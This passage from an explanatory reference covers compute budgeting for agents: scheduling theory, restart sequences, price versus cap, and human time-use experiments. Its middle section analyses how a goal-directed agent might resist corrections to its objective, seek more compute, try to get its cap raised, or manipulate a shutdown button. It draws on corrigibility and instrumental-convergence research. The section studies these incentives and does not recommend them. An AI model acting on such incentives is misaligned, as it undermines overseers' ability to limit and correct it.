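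Let *H*ₖ be the time at which run *k* ends, so run *k* lasts *H*ₖ − *H*ₖ₋₁, and let *r* be the schedule's acceleration ratio. Just before run *k* + 1 ends, the longest finished run is run *k*, so *H*ₖ₊₁ ≤ *r*(*H*ₖ − *H*ₖ₋₁). Let *g*ₖ = *H*ₖ₊₁/*H*ₖ, the factor by which the total time grows. Dividing the inequality by *H*ₖ gives *g*ₖ ≤ *r*(1 − 1/*g*ₖ₋₁).

If the growth factor ever stays level or rises from one run to the next, the later value *g* satisfies *g* ≤ *r*(1 − 1/*g*), so *r* is at least *g*²/(*g* − 1). That expression is never below 4, because it exceeds 4 by (*g* − 2)²/(*g* − 1). If the growth factor always falls instead, it approaches a limit that satisfies the same inequality. Either way, *r* is at least 4. Doubling the run length each time reaches this bound, while multiplying it by 3 or by 1.5 gives 4.5.

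Extra processors reduce the loss. Bernstein and colleagues prove that the best ratio with *m* processors is (*m* + 1)^((*m*+1)/*m*)/*m*. This ratio is 2.6 for two processors and 1.4 for ten, and it approaches 1 as *m* grows.

The same mathematics applies to a developer who doesn't know how much compute a task needs and raises the cap after each failure. *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings* (Angelopoulos and Simon, 2025) mentions a user who submits a job to a cloud service with longer and longer time limits. If the job needs slightly more than four hours and the user reserves one, two, four and then eight hours, the reservations total 15 hours, almost 3.75 times what the job needed. No fixed sequence of limits guarantees a factor below 4, but a random one can do better on average. If each limit is *e* (about 2.72) times the one before and the user draws the starting point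 at random from a suitable distribution, the expected total is at most about 2.72 times what the job needs.

### Soft deadlines and forecast limits

Some limits leave a little time to finish. *Optimal Scheduling of Contract Algorithms with Soft Deadlines* studies interruptions that come with an extra window of up to a fixed fraction of the time elapsed. The program can use the window to complete its current run or start a new one.

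With runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes and a window of one tenth of the elapsed time, a program interrupted at 14 minutes has until 15.4. It can finish the 8-minute run, which ends at 15, instead of returning the 4-minute result. Compared with a single run that ends at the interruption, the worst-case factor falls from 4 to 4/1.1, or about 3.6. A longer window makes starting a new run after the interruption more useful. If the window is half the elapsed time, the program can always use all of it for a new run, which reduces the factor to 2. Anthropic's countdown for Claude, which the model may overrun to finish an action, works like a soft deadline.

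An agent may also have a forecast of its limit. *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2020) shows how to use one without giving up the worst-case guarantee. Suppose the forecast is 60 minutes. The program doubles its run lengths as before, but scales them so that a run ends at exactly 60 minutes. The last run then takes 30 minutes, the one before it 15, and the earlier ones fill the rest. If the forecast is right, the longest finished run takes half the available time. If it is wrong, that run still takes at least a quarter of the available time, the same guarantee as without a forecast.

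But a small error in the forecast can undo this advantage. If the cut comes at 59 minutes, the 30-minute run is unfinished and the program has only the 15-minute result, for a factor of 3.9. Angelopoulos and Kamali therefore add a buffer. With a buffer of 10 percent, the last run takes 27 minutes and ends at minute 54. The factor is then 2.2 if the forecast is right, and no worse if the cut comes up to six minutes early. A developer who trusts the forecast more can accept a worse guarantee to get a better result when the forecast is right. For example, making each run three times as long as the one before, instead of twice, raises the worst case to 4.5 but lowers the factor for a correct forecast to 1.5.

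A forecast can also be a probability distribution. Angelopoulos, Bienkowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Contract Scheduling with Distributional and Multiple Advice* that a program can then guarantee an expected factor of about 2.77 if the distribution is correct, while keeping the worst case at 4. For the least favourable distribution, small errors in the forecast cause only small losses, which is not guaranteed when the forecast is a single predicted time.

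An agent that is told its budget needs none of these precautions, because it can make one run of the full length, for a factor of 1. Knowing the limit can therefore help a contract algorithm as much as a processor four times as fast would, though it may help very little if the algorithm is already interruptible.

### Restarts without an estimate of running time

In the problems so far, a longer run always gives at least as good an answer. Many searches instead either succeed or don't, and an unlucky early choice can make a run very long. Computer scientists call a program a Las Vegas algorithm if its answer is always right but its running time is random. A limit can help such a program even if nobody is short of time, by ending unlucky runs.

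*Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (Ashur and Har-Peled, 2025) gives the example of a program that finishes after one second with probability 1/100 and otherwise runs forever. Left alone, it will probably never finish. If the user restarts it every second, it finishes after 100 seconds on average.

For a less extreme case, suppose a coding agent fixes a bug in 10 minutes with probability 0.4, and otherwise follows a wrong lead and needs 200 minutes. Without restarts, the average is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 200 = 124 minutes. With a restart every 10 minutes, each run succeeds with probability 0.4, so the agent needs 2.5 runs on average, or 25 minutes. Restarts don't always help. If the running time is equally likely to be anything between two bounds, the best policy is to let the run finish.

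When the user knows the distribution of running times, the best policy is to use the same cutoff every time. The user learns nothing new about the distribution from a failed run, and so faces the same choice after each restart. But users rarely know the distribution. Doubling the cutoff after each failure, which seems natural in that case, can make the expected total time infinite. This happens in the example with a 1 percent chance of success, because each further run is twice as long but only 1 percent less likely to be needed.

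Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman solved this problem in 1993 with a fixed sequence of cutoffs that needs no estimate at all:

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

To extend the sequence, the user repeats everything so far and then adds a cutoff twice as long as the longest one. The first 15 runs contain eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8, so each length gets 8 of the 32 units of time. The best length always gets an equal share, and the number of lengths grows only with the logarithm of the total time, so the schedule loses only a logarithmic factor against the best fixed cutoff. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman also proved that no schedule can guarantee a smaller loss than this without knowing the distribution.

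A logarithmic factor can still be large. If the coding agent uses this sequence with a unit of one minute, its average time is about 168 minutes, which is worse than never restarting. The agent makes many runs of 1, 2, 4 and 8 minutes, all too short to succeed. With a unit of 10 minutes, the average is about 29 minutes, close to the ideal of 25. The guarantee holds without any estimate, but a rough estimate of the shortest useful run can greatly reduce the average time.

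Ashur and Har-Peled found a simpler rule that matches the same bound with high probability. Before each run, the user picks a random cutoff *t* with probability proportional to 1/*t*². About 61 percent of cutoffs are one unit, 15 percent are two and 7 percent are three. Ashur and Har-Peled also propose pausing a run at its cutoff instead of ending it, so the user can resume it later when the schedule reaches a longer run.

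Users can also learn a schedule from the running times of earlier problems and adjust it as new problems arrive. *Restart Schedules for Ensembles of Problem Instances* gives methods for both.

Two assumptions limit how far this theory applies to language-model agents. It assumes that a program stops only when it has succeeded, but an agent can hand in a wrong patch and stop. The user then needs a reliable test to decide whether to restart. The basic theory also assumes that each new run starts from nothing. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) used coding agents and an alarm that predicts failure to compare restarts from scratch with restarts that keep earlier work. For the model Qwen3.6-27B, almost all the benefit of restarting came from the saved work. The model resolved 66.6 percent of tasks without restarts, 66.8 percent when each alarm led to a restart from scratch, and 71.8 percent when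 the new run could inspect the earlier edits and choose whether to apply them.

### When a fixed amount beats a self-chosen one

Schedules of runs and restarts don't determine how much compute a task should get. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman compared two ways to regulate a firm whose costs the regulator doesn't know. The regulator can set a price and let the firm decide how much to produce, or set the quantity directly. A price lets the firm use what it knows about its costs, while a fixed quantity keeps output on target even if those costs are unusual. A developer can likewise charge an agent for compute and let it choose how much to use, or fix the amount. The calculation below borrows the structure of Weitzman's model, but it is an illustration made for this reference, not a published result about AI agents.

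Suppose that *x* units of compute bring a benefit of (*a* + θ)*x* − β*x*²/2 and cost *c* per unit. Here *a* is the value of the first unit on an average task, and β is the rate at which further units lose value. θ is the difference between the first unit's value on a particular task and that average, and it has mean zero and variance σ² across tasks. The best amount of compute for a task is (*a* + θ − *c*)/β, and using *d* units more or less than that reduces the net benefit by β*d*²/2.

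A developer who doesn't know θ does best by fixing the amount at (*a* − *c*)/β for every task. This differs from the best amount by θ/β, so the average loss is σ²/(2β). An agent that chooses for itself can respond to θ but may misjudge it. If its errors have bias *b* and variance τ², its average loss is (*b*² + τ²)/(2β). The fixed amount is therefore better exactly when *b*² + τ² is greater than σ², meaning that the agent's mean squared error in judging θ exceeds the variance of θ across tasks.

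With β = 1 and σ = 3, the fixed amount loses 4.5 on average. An agent with *b* = 2 and τ = 1 loses 2.5, so it should choose for itself. An agent with *b* = 3 and τ = 1 loses 5, so the fixed amount is slightly better. Most of that agent's loss comes from its bias. Someone with records of its past runs can measure the bias and subtract it, which reduces the loss to 0.5. The remaining loss comes from random errors, which are harder to remove.

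A fixed amount avoids the agent's errors about individual tasks, but the developer can still misjudge what the average task needs. An error of *m* raises the loss from a fixed amount to (σ² + *m*²)/(2β). With *m* = 2, the loss is 6.5, compared with 5 for the more biased agent.

Combining the agent's choice with the fixed amount can work better than using either alone. Suppose an agent has no bias but large random errors that are unrelated to θ, with τ = 4. The average loss is 8 if the agent follows its own estimates and 4.5 under the fixed amount. If the developer starts from the fixed amount and moves 36 percent of the way toward the agent's choice, the average loss falls to 2.9. That weight is σ²/(σ² + τ²), or 9/25.

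### When cost rises steeply

So far each unit of compute has cost the same. But when an agent re-reads its whole history every round, each round costs more than the last. Suppose the cost is now *cx* + γ*x*²/2, where γ measures how steeply the unit cost rises. If the agent takes the rising cost into account, β + γ replaces β in the two loss formulas. Both losses shrink, but the fixed amount is still better only when *b*² + τ² exceeds σ².

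The result is different if the developer charges the agent a flat price per unit, equal to the cost of the last unit on an average task. The agent then uses too much compute on demanding tasks and too little on easy ones. With β = 1 and γ = 2, a task with θ = 3 should get one unit more than average, but the agent uses three more. Even if it judges every task perfectly, it loses 6 on average, while the fixed amount loses 1.5. In general, a perfectly informed agent facing a flat price does worse than the fixed amount whenever γ is greater than β. This matches Weitzman's finding with the roles of cost and benefit exchanged. In both cases, a fixed quantity is better when the steeper curve is the one the price does not reflect.

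A developer can avoid the problem by telling the agent the full cost of its next step. Otherwise, a steeply rising cost is a reason to fix the agent's compute budget, even if the agent understands its tasks well.

### Combining a cap with self-chosen stopping

In this calculation, the agent must use exactly the same fixed amount of compute on every task, whereas a cap lets it stop early on easy ones.

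Suppose half of all tasks deserve 7 units of compute and half deserve 13, which again gives σ = 3. An agent overestimates every task, by 2 units half the time and by 4 the other half, so *b* = 3 and τ = 1. It uses 9 or 11 units on easy tasks and 15 or 17 on hard ones. The table shows the average loss under different rules, with β = 1.

| Rule | Average loss |
|---|---|
| Exactly 10 units on every task | 4.5 |
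| Agent chooses, no cap | 5.0 |
| Agent chooses, cap of 10 | 3.9 |
| Agent chooses, cap of 13 | 2.5 |

The cap of 13 corrects the agent's choices on hard tasks without changing those on easy tasks. Even the cap of 10 does better than the fixed amount of 10, because the agent sometimes stops at 9 on an easy task. The best cap in this example is the right amount for a hard task, which is well above the average.

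A cap doesn't help an agent that stops too early. If the same agent underestimated every task by 2 or 4 units, it would use at most 11 units, below the cap of 13, so its loss would stay at 5. The developer would need to set a minimum amount of work or correct the agent's estimates. The direction of an agent's bias therefore matters as much as its size in choosing between these rules.

### What worst-case guarantees leave out

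The factor of four assumes that the cut comes at the worst possible moment. Angelopoulos and Simon say this kind of analysis is often overly pessimistic. With a doubling schedule, the factor is about 2 just after a run ends and rises to nearly 4 just before the next run ends. If the cut is equally likely at any time in between, the average is about 3. Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing also studied deadlines with a known probability distribution, where a program can schedule its runs to maximize the expected quality of its answer. The resulting schedule is good on average but, as Angelopoulos and Kamali note, has no worst-case guarantee.

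The factor also measures running time, not the quality of the answer. A solver that closes the gap to a complete answer at a rate of 0.1 per second reaches 99.8 percent of the full value in 60 seconds and 78 percent in 15 seconds, so cutting its time by a factor of four loses about a fifth of the value. Cutting the time from 12 seconds to 3 lowers the result from 70 percent to 26 percent, a loss of almost two thirds. If a bug needs at least ten minutes of work, a quarter of a 30-minute limit is too short to fix it.

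The comparison can also be unfair when a program has several problems to solve. In *Interruptible Algorithms for Multiproblem Solving*, Angelopoulos and López-Ortiz (2018) point out that the standard measure compares the program with an ideal one that works on only one of them. With ten problems on one processor, the best possible acceleration ratio is 28.5. If the ideal program also has to divide its time among all ten, the ratio is 2.85. The first figure would mislead a developer who has ten open bugs and needs to fix them all.

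Neither the doubling schedule nor the restart sequence includes a rule for giving up. If the agent cannot fix a bug, both continue until someone stops them, so a developer who uses either still has to set a total limit.

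## The theory of what an agent would do about its own limit

So far the limit on an agent's compute has been fixed, and the only problem has been how to use that compute well. But an agent that pursues a goal may do better by its own measure if the limit changes, so it can have a reason to prefer one limit to another. Such an agent "wants" more compute only in the sense that more compute would raise the expected value of its objective.

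### An agent that never finishes checking

Suppose an agent has finished a task worth 1,000 and thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the work is wrong, which lowers its expected value by 10. Each check catches half of the remaining faults, and the agent repairs whatever it catches, so each check halves the chance of error. The first check adds 5 to the expected value, the second 2.5, the third 1.25 and the fourth 0.625.

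If each check subtracts 1 from the agent's payoff, the agent stops after three. If checks subtract nothing, it never stops, because the gain from each check shrinks but never reaches zero. If checks subtract nothing but the harness allows only three, the agent also stops after three, though a fourth check would gain it 0.625 and removing the cap would gain it 1.25 in total. The number of checks alone therefore doesn't show whether the agent chose to stop or reached a cap.

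The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the same problem without numbers in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He imagines an agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, and then to check again. The benefit of each check falls steeply, but the agent continues as long as no other action has a higher expected value. A modest goal therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent will use few resources, because it can always become a little surer that it has reached the goal.

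### Why most goals favour more resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro had already argued that agents with larger goals would want more resources too. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) lists tendencies that he expects in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless its designers counteract them, and acquiring resources is one. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot built to win as many games of chess as possible. The robot needs computing power to run its algorithms and could use money for chess books and tutors, so more of either would help it win more games, even though its goal includes neither.

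Bostrom generalized this into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that some intermediate aims, including acquiring resources, are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. But the chess robot and the paperclip agent seek more resources for different reasons. Another unit of compute may always be quite valuable to the robot because its goal has no end. The same unit has only a tiny value to the paperclip agent, whose goal has an end.

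*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turned the argument into theorems. Its model divides the world into regions, and the agent's actions in each region can use or produce resources. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that ties up some resources for a while and produces new ones with no permanent loss, as a solar panel eventually generates the energy it took to build. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and a cheap lunch there would let it get a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every optimal plan takes resources from that region. This remains true if the agent cares a little about the region, provided the improvement elsewhere is worth more to it than what it would lose there.

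In their toy example, the agent can burn a bit in one region to get energy and use it to turn a 0 into a 1 in another. It burns nearly every bit in a region it doesn't care about, as long as the other regions start with enough zeros. Once every bit in the other regions is a 1, it has no use for more energy. Unlike Bostrom's agent, it knows for certain when its work is done.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to test the instrumental convergence thesis and finds that even an agent with randomly selected desires is biased toward choices that leave less to chance. Checking repeatedly to reduce doubt is an extreme case of such a choice.

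### Where the arguments need computation to be free

Bostrom states the assumption that his argument for endless testing needs: the agent would continue "if there were no relevant cost to the agent of doing so". If each check subtracts a fixed amount from the agent's payoff, however small, the agent eventually stops. In the example, it stops after nine checks when that amount is 0.01 and after thirteen when it is 0.001.

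An agent may never stop checking if each check uses less compute than the one before. Suppose the first check uses 1 unit, each later one uses half as much as the last, and every check is worth five times the compute it uses. The agent then never stops. Bostrom relies on a similar decline when he argues that a very advanced agent would go on acquiring resources despite steeply declining returns. He adds that discounting the future wouldn't stop it, because discounting reduces the value of the resources it would use later as much as the value of what it would gain. By contrast, a coding agent that re-reads its whole history every round uses more compute per round as it works.

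The agent's objective must also include the cost of computation. If only the developer pays, the agent loses nothing by computing more, and the condition for endless checking holds.

Omohundro's argument rests on a weaker assumption, that resources bring in more value than the agent gives up to get them. The chess robot will therefore keep acquiring compute as long as the extra wins are worth more than what it gives up. He also expects such a system to be thrifty. Under his resource balance principle, an agent divides its resources so that one more unit would add the same value wherever it went. If the checking agent had a second task on which each unit of compute always earned 1, it would move to that task after three checks, even with no penalty for compute in its objective. Scarcity would limit the checking as a penalty would, but it would not reduce the agent's demand for compute, since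 every extra unit would still earn 1 on the second task.

Bostrom notes that an agent may also prefer to have less knowledge and intelligence if they take time, effort or storage. His example is the sea squirt larva, which fixes itself to a rock and then digests part of its own brain.

The theorems of Benson-Tilsen and Soares also assume that computation is free, since the agent has the best plan without needing time or effort to find it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say the model is not suited to predicting when an agent with bounded computation would start to gather resources. The theorems cover only "cheap lunches", which are actions that return more resources than they use. An agent doesn't get back the tokens it uses for a check, so checking doesn't qualify. Asking the developer for a larger budget would qualify if the request took 200 tokens and brought 20,000.

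All these arguments are about agents that maximize an expected value. Finding out how language models behave near their limits requires observing them in use.

### A price, a cap or a bounded task

A developer can add a penalty for compute use to the agent's objective, enforce a cap from outside, or assign only tasks that are bounded in scope, time and resources. The table shows these remedies applied to the checking example. The last column gives the change in the agent's expected value from running one more check.

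| Rule | Checks run | Value of one more check |
|---|---|---|
| No price and no cap | No end | Always above zero |
| Price of 1 per check | 3 | −0.375 |
| Cap of 3, no price | 3 | 0.625 |
| Cap of 10, no price | 10 | 0.005 |
| Price of 1 and cap of 10 | 3 | −0.375 |
| Work counts only if it took at most 3 checks | 3 | −998.75 |

With a price, the agent has no reason to run a fourth check. But the developer may set the price wrong, and the harm then depends on how fast the gains fall. Suppose a check costs the developer 1, but the price in the objective is only 0.1. The agent runs six checks, and the developer's net gain drops from 5.75 to 3.8. At a price of 10, the agent runs no checks, and the developer loses the whole 5.75. If the gains fall slowly instead, with the *n*th step worth 10/*n*, a price of 0.1 leads the agent to take about 100 steps when 10 would be best, which turns a net gain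 of 19 into a loss of 48.

A developer who sees the bills can correct the penalty that the agent's objective places on each check, but the agent may have a reason to oppose the correction. If the developer raises the penalty from 0.1 to 1, the agent will run three checks in future instead of six, which is worse by its present objective (8.45 against 9.24). Omohundro and Bostrom both argue that agents generally have this kind of reason to keep their goals. The same reasoning favours the developer when the penalty is right, because an agent that counts each check as a loss of 1 has no reason to want a lower penalty, which would lead it to run checks that it now considers wasteful.

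*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) objects to penalties on broader grounds. If an agent's goal rewards deceiving its programmers, a penalty for deception gives it a reason to look for deceptions that the penalty's definition misses. The paper compares this to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. The objection is weaker against a price on compute, because the developer doesn't want to forbid compute. When the price equals the true cost, the amount of compute that is best for the agent is also best for the developer. The objection is stronger when the price covers only part of the cost, because an agent that is charged for tokens but not for a reviewer's time has no reason to save that time.

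A cap works without setting a price or trusting the agent's estimates, but it leaves the agent with an incentive to get more. Soares and colleagues call it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". How much this matters depends on the goal and on how high the cap is. With a cap of three, the agent would gain 1.25 if the cap were removed. With a cap of ten, it would gain about 0.01, which even a slight downside to asking for more would outweigh. For the chess robot, no cap is high enough to make asking for more not worthwhile in this way.

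In the earlier comparison of fixed and self-chosen amounts, a generous cap reduced the developer's loss. These incentives are a second reason to set one. A generous cap also works well with a price. With a price of 1 and a cap of ten checks, the agent stops by itself after three and has nothing to gain from a higher cap. The cap takes effect only if the price or the agent's estimate of its own doubt is badly wrong.

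Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, would change the task instead. He argues that the reasons to gather resources apply to goals of indefinite scope and duration, which practical tasks seldom have. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it has received, and would have none however intelligent it became, so gathering resources for the long term would bring no net benefit. Drexler says that developers conventionally limit an objective's purpose, scope of action, resources and permissible side effects.

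A bound on scope alone does not end the checking. Making thirty-two paperclips and translating one sentence are both small goals, but a translator with a slight doubt and no penalty for using compute could re-read its sentence forever. The bound on resources has to stop it, and the agent's incentive depends on how the developer writes that bound. If the bound is only an external cap, a fourth check is still worth 0.625 to the agent, but if work that took more than three checks doesn't count as success, a fourth check makes the agent fail the task.

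Bounded tasks may be too small to be useful. In the earlier example of two checks that matter only together, a task that allows one check is useless. A fault in a web shop may lie in how the payment code and the order records interact, and two tasks that each examine one of them would miss it. Drexler replies that broad services can consist of many bounded tasks, such as finding out what users need, supplying resources, monitoring quality and upgrading the systems that do the work. This is plausible, but the program that assigns the tasks must still decide when to stop assigning them, so it needs its own budget. Drexler accepts that a large collection of such services would tend to accumulate resources, as an economy does, but he denies that this makes it an agent with a will.

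### Making an agent indifferent to its limit

A developer who relies on a cap could also try to make the agent indifferent to it. Soares and colleagues call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a correction. They study the simple case of a button that shuts the agent down. A cap that ends a run is similar to a shutdown button, so much of their analysis applies to caps too.

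The basic technique comes from *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010). The designer picks an event and adds compensation to the agent's objective in every outcome where the event happens. The compensation is the agent's expected value without the event minus its expected value with it, so the agent values the two cases equally. Armstrong proves that the agent's decisions before the event then don't depend on how likely the event is.

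In the checking example with free checks, stopping after three checks leaves an expected value of 998.75, while endless checking approaches 1,000, so the right compensation is 1.25. If the designer adds only 0.5, the agent still gains 0.75 by avoiding the stop. If the designer adds 5, the agent gains 3.75 by being stopped and so has a reason to cause the stop. Soares and colleagues prove that a fixed reward for shutdown fails in these two ways when it is too low or too high. The compensation must also match the agent's beliefs, even if they are wrong. An agent that wrongly starts with a doubt of 8 percent would need 10 instead of 1.25.

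Exact compensation would remove the main benefit of disclosing a budget, because an agent indifferent to its compute cap would ignore the cap when it plans. Soares and colleagues prove that, until someone presses the button, an indifferent agent acts as if nobody ever will. The capped agent might begin the earlier example's 100,000-token rewrite with only 60,000 tokens left, because the compensation makes up for the loss in its objective.

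Two more problems follow from the same proof. The agent won't give up even a little to ensure that the programs it creates also obey the button. It may also have a reason to arrange for bad news to trigger the button, because it counts only the cases where the button isn't pressed. Suppose its objective is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, for an average of 5. If the agent arranges for tails to trigger the button, it counts only heads and expects 10, though the coin is no more likely to land heads.

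The designer also cannot simply require the agent to preserve its shutdown behaviour above everything else. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent might use valuable resources to verify repeatedly that it could still shut down, which is the problem of endless checking again, this time applied to the limit itself.

Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. Since the agent wants the run to end, it has no reason to prolong it for its own sake. It might manipulate people into ending the run early, but Goldstein and Robinson argue that they can overcome this problem.

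An agent might also accept a limit because the limit carries information. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies systems that learn from people what is valuable. Such a system has a reason to obey a shutdown instruction as long as the instruction carries information about which actions lead to good results. Similarly, the checking agent could infer from a well-chosen cap of three that a check costs the developer between 0.625 and 1.25. If the agent takes this cost as its own, it gains nothing from a fourth check. But Carey shows that the reason to obey can disappear if the programmers make a mistake in the reward functions that the system considers. If none of those functions includes a cost for compute, the agent cannot learn the cost from the cap, and a fourth check is again worth 0.625 to it.

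## Experiments on how people budget their thinking

The theory of self-chosen stopping assumes that a decision maker can roughly estimate how much more thinking will help and how much time and effort it will take. Psychologists have tested for decades whether people can do this. They have also studied limits set from outside, because people do much of their thinking under time limits.

### Resource-rational analysis

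A researcher needs a standard to judge whether someone stopped thinking too early or too late. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, describe a method for deriving one. The researcher first states the problem that people use a mental ability to solve, then makes assumptions about which mental operations they can perform and how much time or effort each takes. These assumptions determine the best strategy a human brain could carry out, given the same trade-off between value and time or effort as in a metalevel decision problem.

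The penalty for using a strategy depends on how long it runs, how much mental capacity it ties up and what else the person could do with that capacity. The researcher then compares the strategy's predictions with people's behaviour. If they differ, the researcher revises the assumptions and repeats the process, or stops if the assumptions are already realistic enough.

Lieder and Griffiths think evolution and learning have already found good strategies for most everyday decisions, much as a designer chooses a bounded-optimal program before the agent runs. They don't assume that people work out the best strategy in their heads.

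The best strategy can involve little thought. Suppose that each time a person imagines how a choice will turn out, the imagined result favours the better option 70 percent of the time. The majority of three imagined results then favours it 78.4 percent of the time. If imagining a result takes one unit of time and acting takes three, a person who imagines one result makes 0.7 good choices every four units, or 0.175 per unit. A person who imagines three makes 0.784 every six units, or only 0.131 per unit. Imagining three results gives the higher rate only when acting takes much longer, for example thirty times as long as imagining one result.

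Lieder and Griffiths report a general analysis in which imagining a single result before choosing is best whenever acting takes at most three times as long as imagining. Someone who decides this way picks each option about as often as it pays off, as people usually do in repeated gambles. Always picking the better option would win more. When the stakes rise, it is best to imagine more results, and people move toward always picking the better option.

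When people earn points for simple visual judgments, such as whether more dots are moving left or right, researchers can calculate how much evidence earns the most points per second. Lieder and Griffiths report that people gather more evidence than that, whereas research on judgment often concluded that people decide too quickly.

### Paying to look ahead

Planning is harder to study because nobody can see which possibilities a person has considered. Four experiments made this visible by having people plan with mouse clicks, each standing for one computation. Participants moved a cartoon spider through a web in three steps. Each of the web's 16 circles hid a gain or loss of 5 or 10 points, with all four values equally likely. Before moving, a participant could click on a circle to reveal its value, but then had to wait three seconds before clicking again. Moving the spider ended the planning.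 Participants earned one cent for every two points.

The researchers calculated the best policy for choosing clicks and deciding when to stop. Its one adjustable number is the cost of a click, which they estimated from each person's behaviour. In the first experiment, the 95 participants earned 4.94 points more per round than random clicking would have, and 0.92 points less than the best policy could have with the same number of clicks. The best policy predicted the clicks of 45 participants better than any rival model. For 41 others, the best match was a simpler rule of always looking further along the route that currently seems most promising. In this web, that rule is close to the best policy.

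Participants were worse at deciding when to stop than at choosing where to look. The best policy stops mainly when one route is well ahead of the next best. People responded to this lead only about a third as strongly as the best policy does (1.68 against 4.64 on the same statistical scale). They responded to the value of the best route, regardless of its lead, almost as strongly as the best policy does (0.82 against 0.99). As a result, they tended to stop too early when two routes were close and too late when one was clearly ahead. Random slips cannot easily explain this pattern, since they would have weakened both responses.

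In the second experiment, the researchers changed where the large gains and losses lay. People compared first steps when these were at the start of each route, but followed one route to its end before looking at another when they were at the end. In the third experiment, participants could click anywhere, and when the largest values were at the end, most of them looked there first. Participants also clicked in the order in which the spider would move more often than the best policy would, though they lost little by doing so. When values were equally spread, 92 percent of their clicks followed that order, compared with 76 percent under the best policy.

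People also did better than the myopic rule, which looks only one step ahead and generally predicted their clicks poorly.

These experiments gave people much of what the theory requires. The researchers told participants how likely each value was, used a quiz to check that they had understood, and kept the delay after each click constant. A programmer who opens an unfamiliar file isn't given such probabilities. The experiments also can't show whether people clicked too much or too little overall, because the researchers inferred how burdensome each click was from how much people clicked. Lieder and Griffiths report that in related planning research, people achieved about 86 percent of the best possible trade-off between the quality of the decision and the time it took. Their individual planning steps matched the best strategy only about 55 percent of the time, so many of the mismatches must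 have done little harm.

### The chess clock

A chess clock imposes a time limit that players know about, but they choose how long to spend on each move. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues, 2025) used 12.5 million games from the website Lichess to test whether players spend their time where it is most useful.

To measure the benefit of thinking in a position, the researchers ran the chess program Stockfish twice, once with a very shallow search and once with a search 15 levels deep. The benefit is the difference in the chance of winning between the deep search's move and the shallow search's move, with the deep search judging both. In one position, the shallow search captures a pawn with the queen, but the deep search finds that this capture lets the opponent force checkmate, so thinking is very valuable there. If both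 searches pick the same move, the benefit is zero.

Players thought longer when the benefit was larger, under all eleven time limits. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, the average time for a move rose by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and about 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games, which is 1.1 percent of the starting time in both. Stronger players matched their time to the benefit more closely, although Russek and colleagues call the difference modest. The relationship is reliable across millions of moves but weak within a single game, where the correlation was roughly 0.1 to 0.2, so the time a player spends on one move is a poor guide to how much thought it warranted.

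A player can't know the true benefit before thinking. Russek and colleagues therefore also calculated an expected benefit, which is high when several moves look about equally good and a closer look could change their ranking. This measure predicted thinking time better than the true benefit did. It also explained why players sometimes think for a long time even when the first move they would consider turns out to be the best.

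The study's most useful feature for the theory is that it measures what a player loses by thinking longer. Most earlier experiments assumed this loss, but Russek and colleagues calculated how much a player's chance of winning falls as the clock runs down. The loss grows faster than the time spent, and it is larger when less time remains. Suppose that using a fraction *f* of the remaining time lowers the chance of winning by *f*². With 60 seconds left, a benefit of 0.04 justifies at most 12 seconds of thought and a benefit of 0.16 at most 24 seconds, so four times the benefit justifies only twice the time. With 120 seconds left, both times double. Players' actual thinking times followed this general pattern, rising more and more slowly with the benefit and increasing with the time limit.

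In other respects, players departed from the policy implied by the measured value of time. They should have moved faster and faster as their time ran out, but the remaining time affected them too little, and they were slowest in the middle of the game. Russek and colleagues suggest that players decide on their opening moves before the game, which Stockfish does not take into account. A stricter test on millions of Lichess moves compares the gain from thinking longer now with the loss of time for later moves. By that standard, players adjust their attention less than they should.

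Chess players can divide their thinking time well without predicting how much more thought would help. A player who thinks until one move is clearly better than the others will automatically spend longer on positions where the choice is close. Russek and colleagues claim only that players behave as if they estimate the benefit of thinking.

### Settling for less as time passes

People usually have low confidence in answers that took them a long time. Ackerman (2013), in *A Metacognitive Stopping Rule for Problem Solving*, explains this with a diminishing criterion, in which the confidence people require before they stop falls as they spend more time on a problem. If they instead always worked until they were, say, 80 percent sure, their final confidence would be about 80 percent however long they took.

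In one experiment, 44 students solved word puzzles such as "pine, crab, sauce", where the answer is a word that combines with all three (apple). The students rated their confidence after three seconds and then every 15 seconds. Half of them could also answer "don't know". In that group, on puzzles that took less time than average, the first rating averaged 33 percent and the students kept working. On the slowest quarter of puzzles, the final rating also averaged 33 percent, but the students submitted their answers. After a long effort, they accepted a level of confidence that had been too low for them at the start, even though they could have declined to answer.

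A falling standard can be reasonable. If a wrong answer carries no penalty, a guess with a one-in-three chance of being right is better than "don't know". It may also make sense to lower the standard as the easy improvements run out, and Lieder and Griffiths report that a resource-rational model of planning correctly predicted such a decline.

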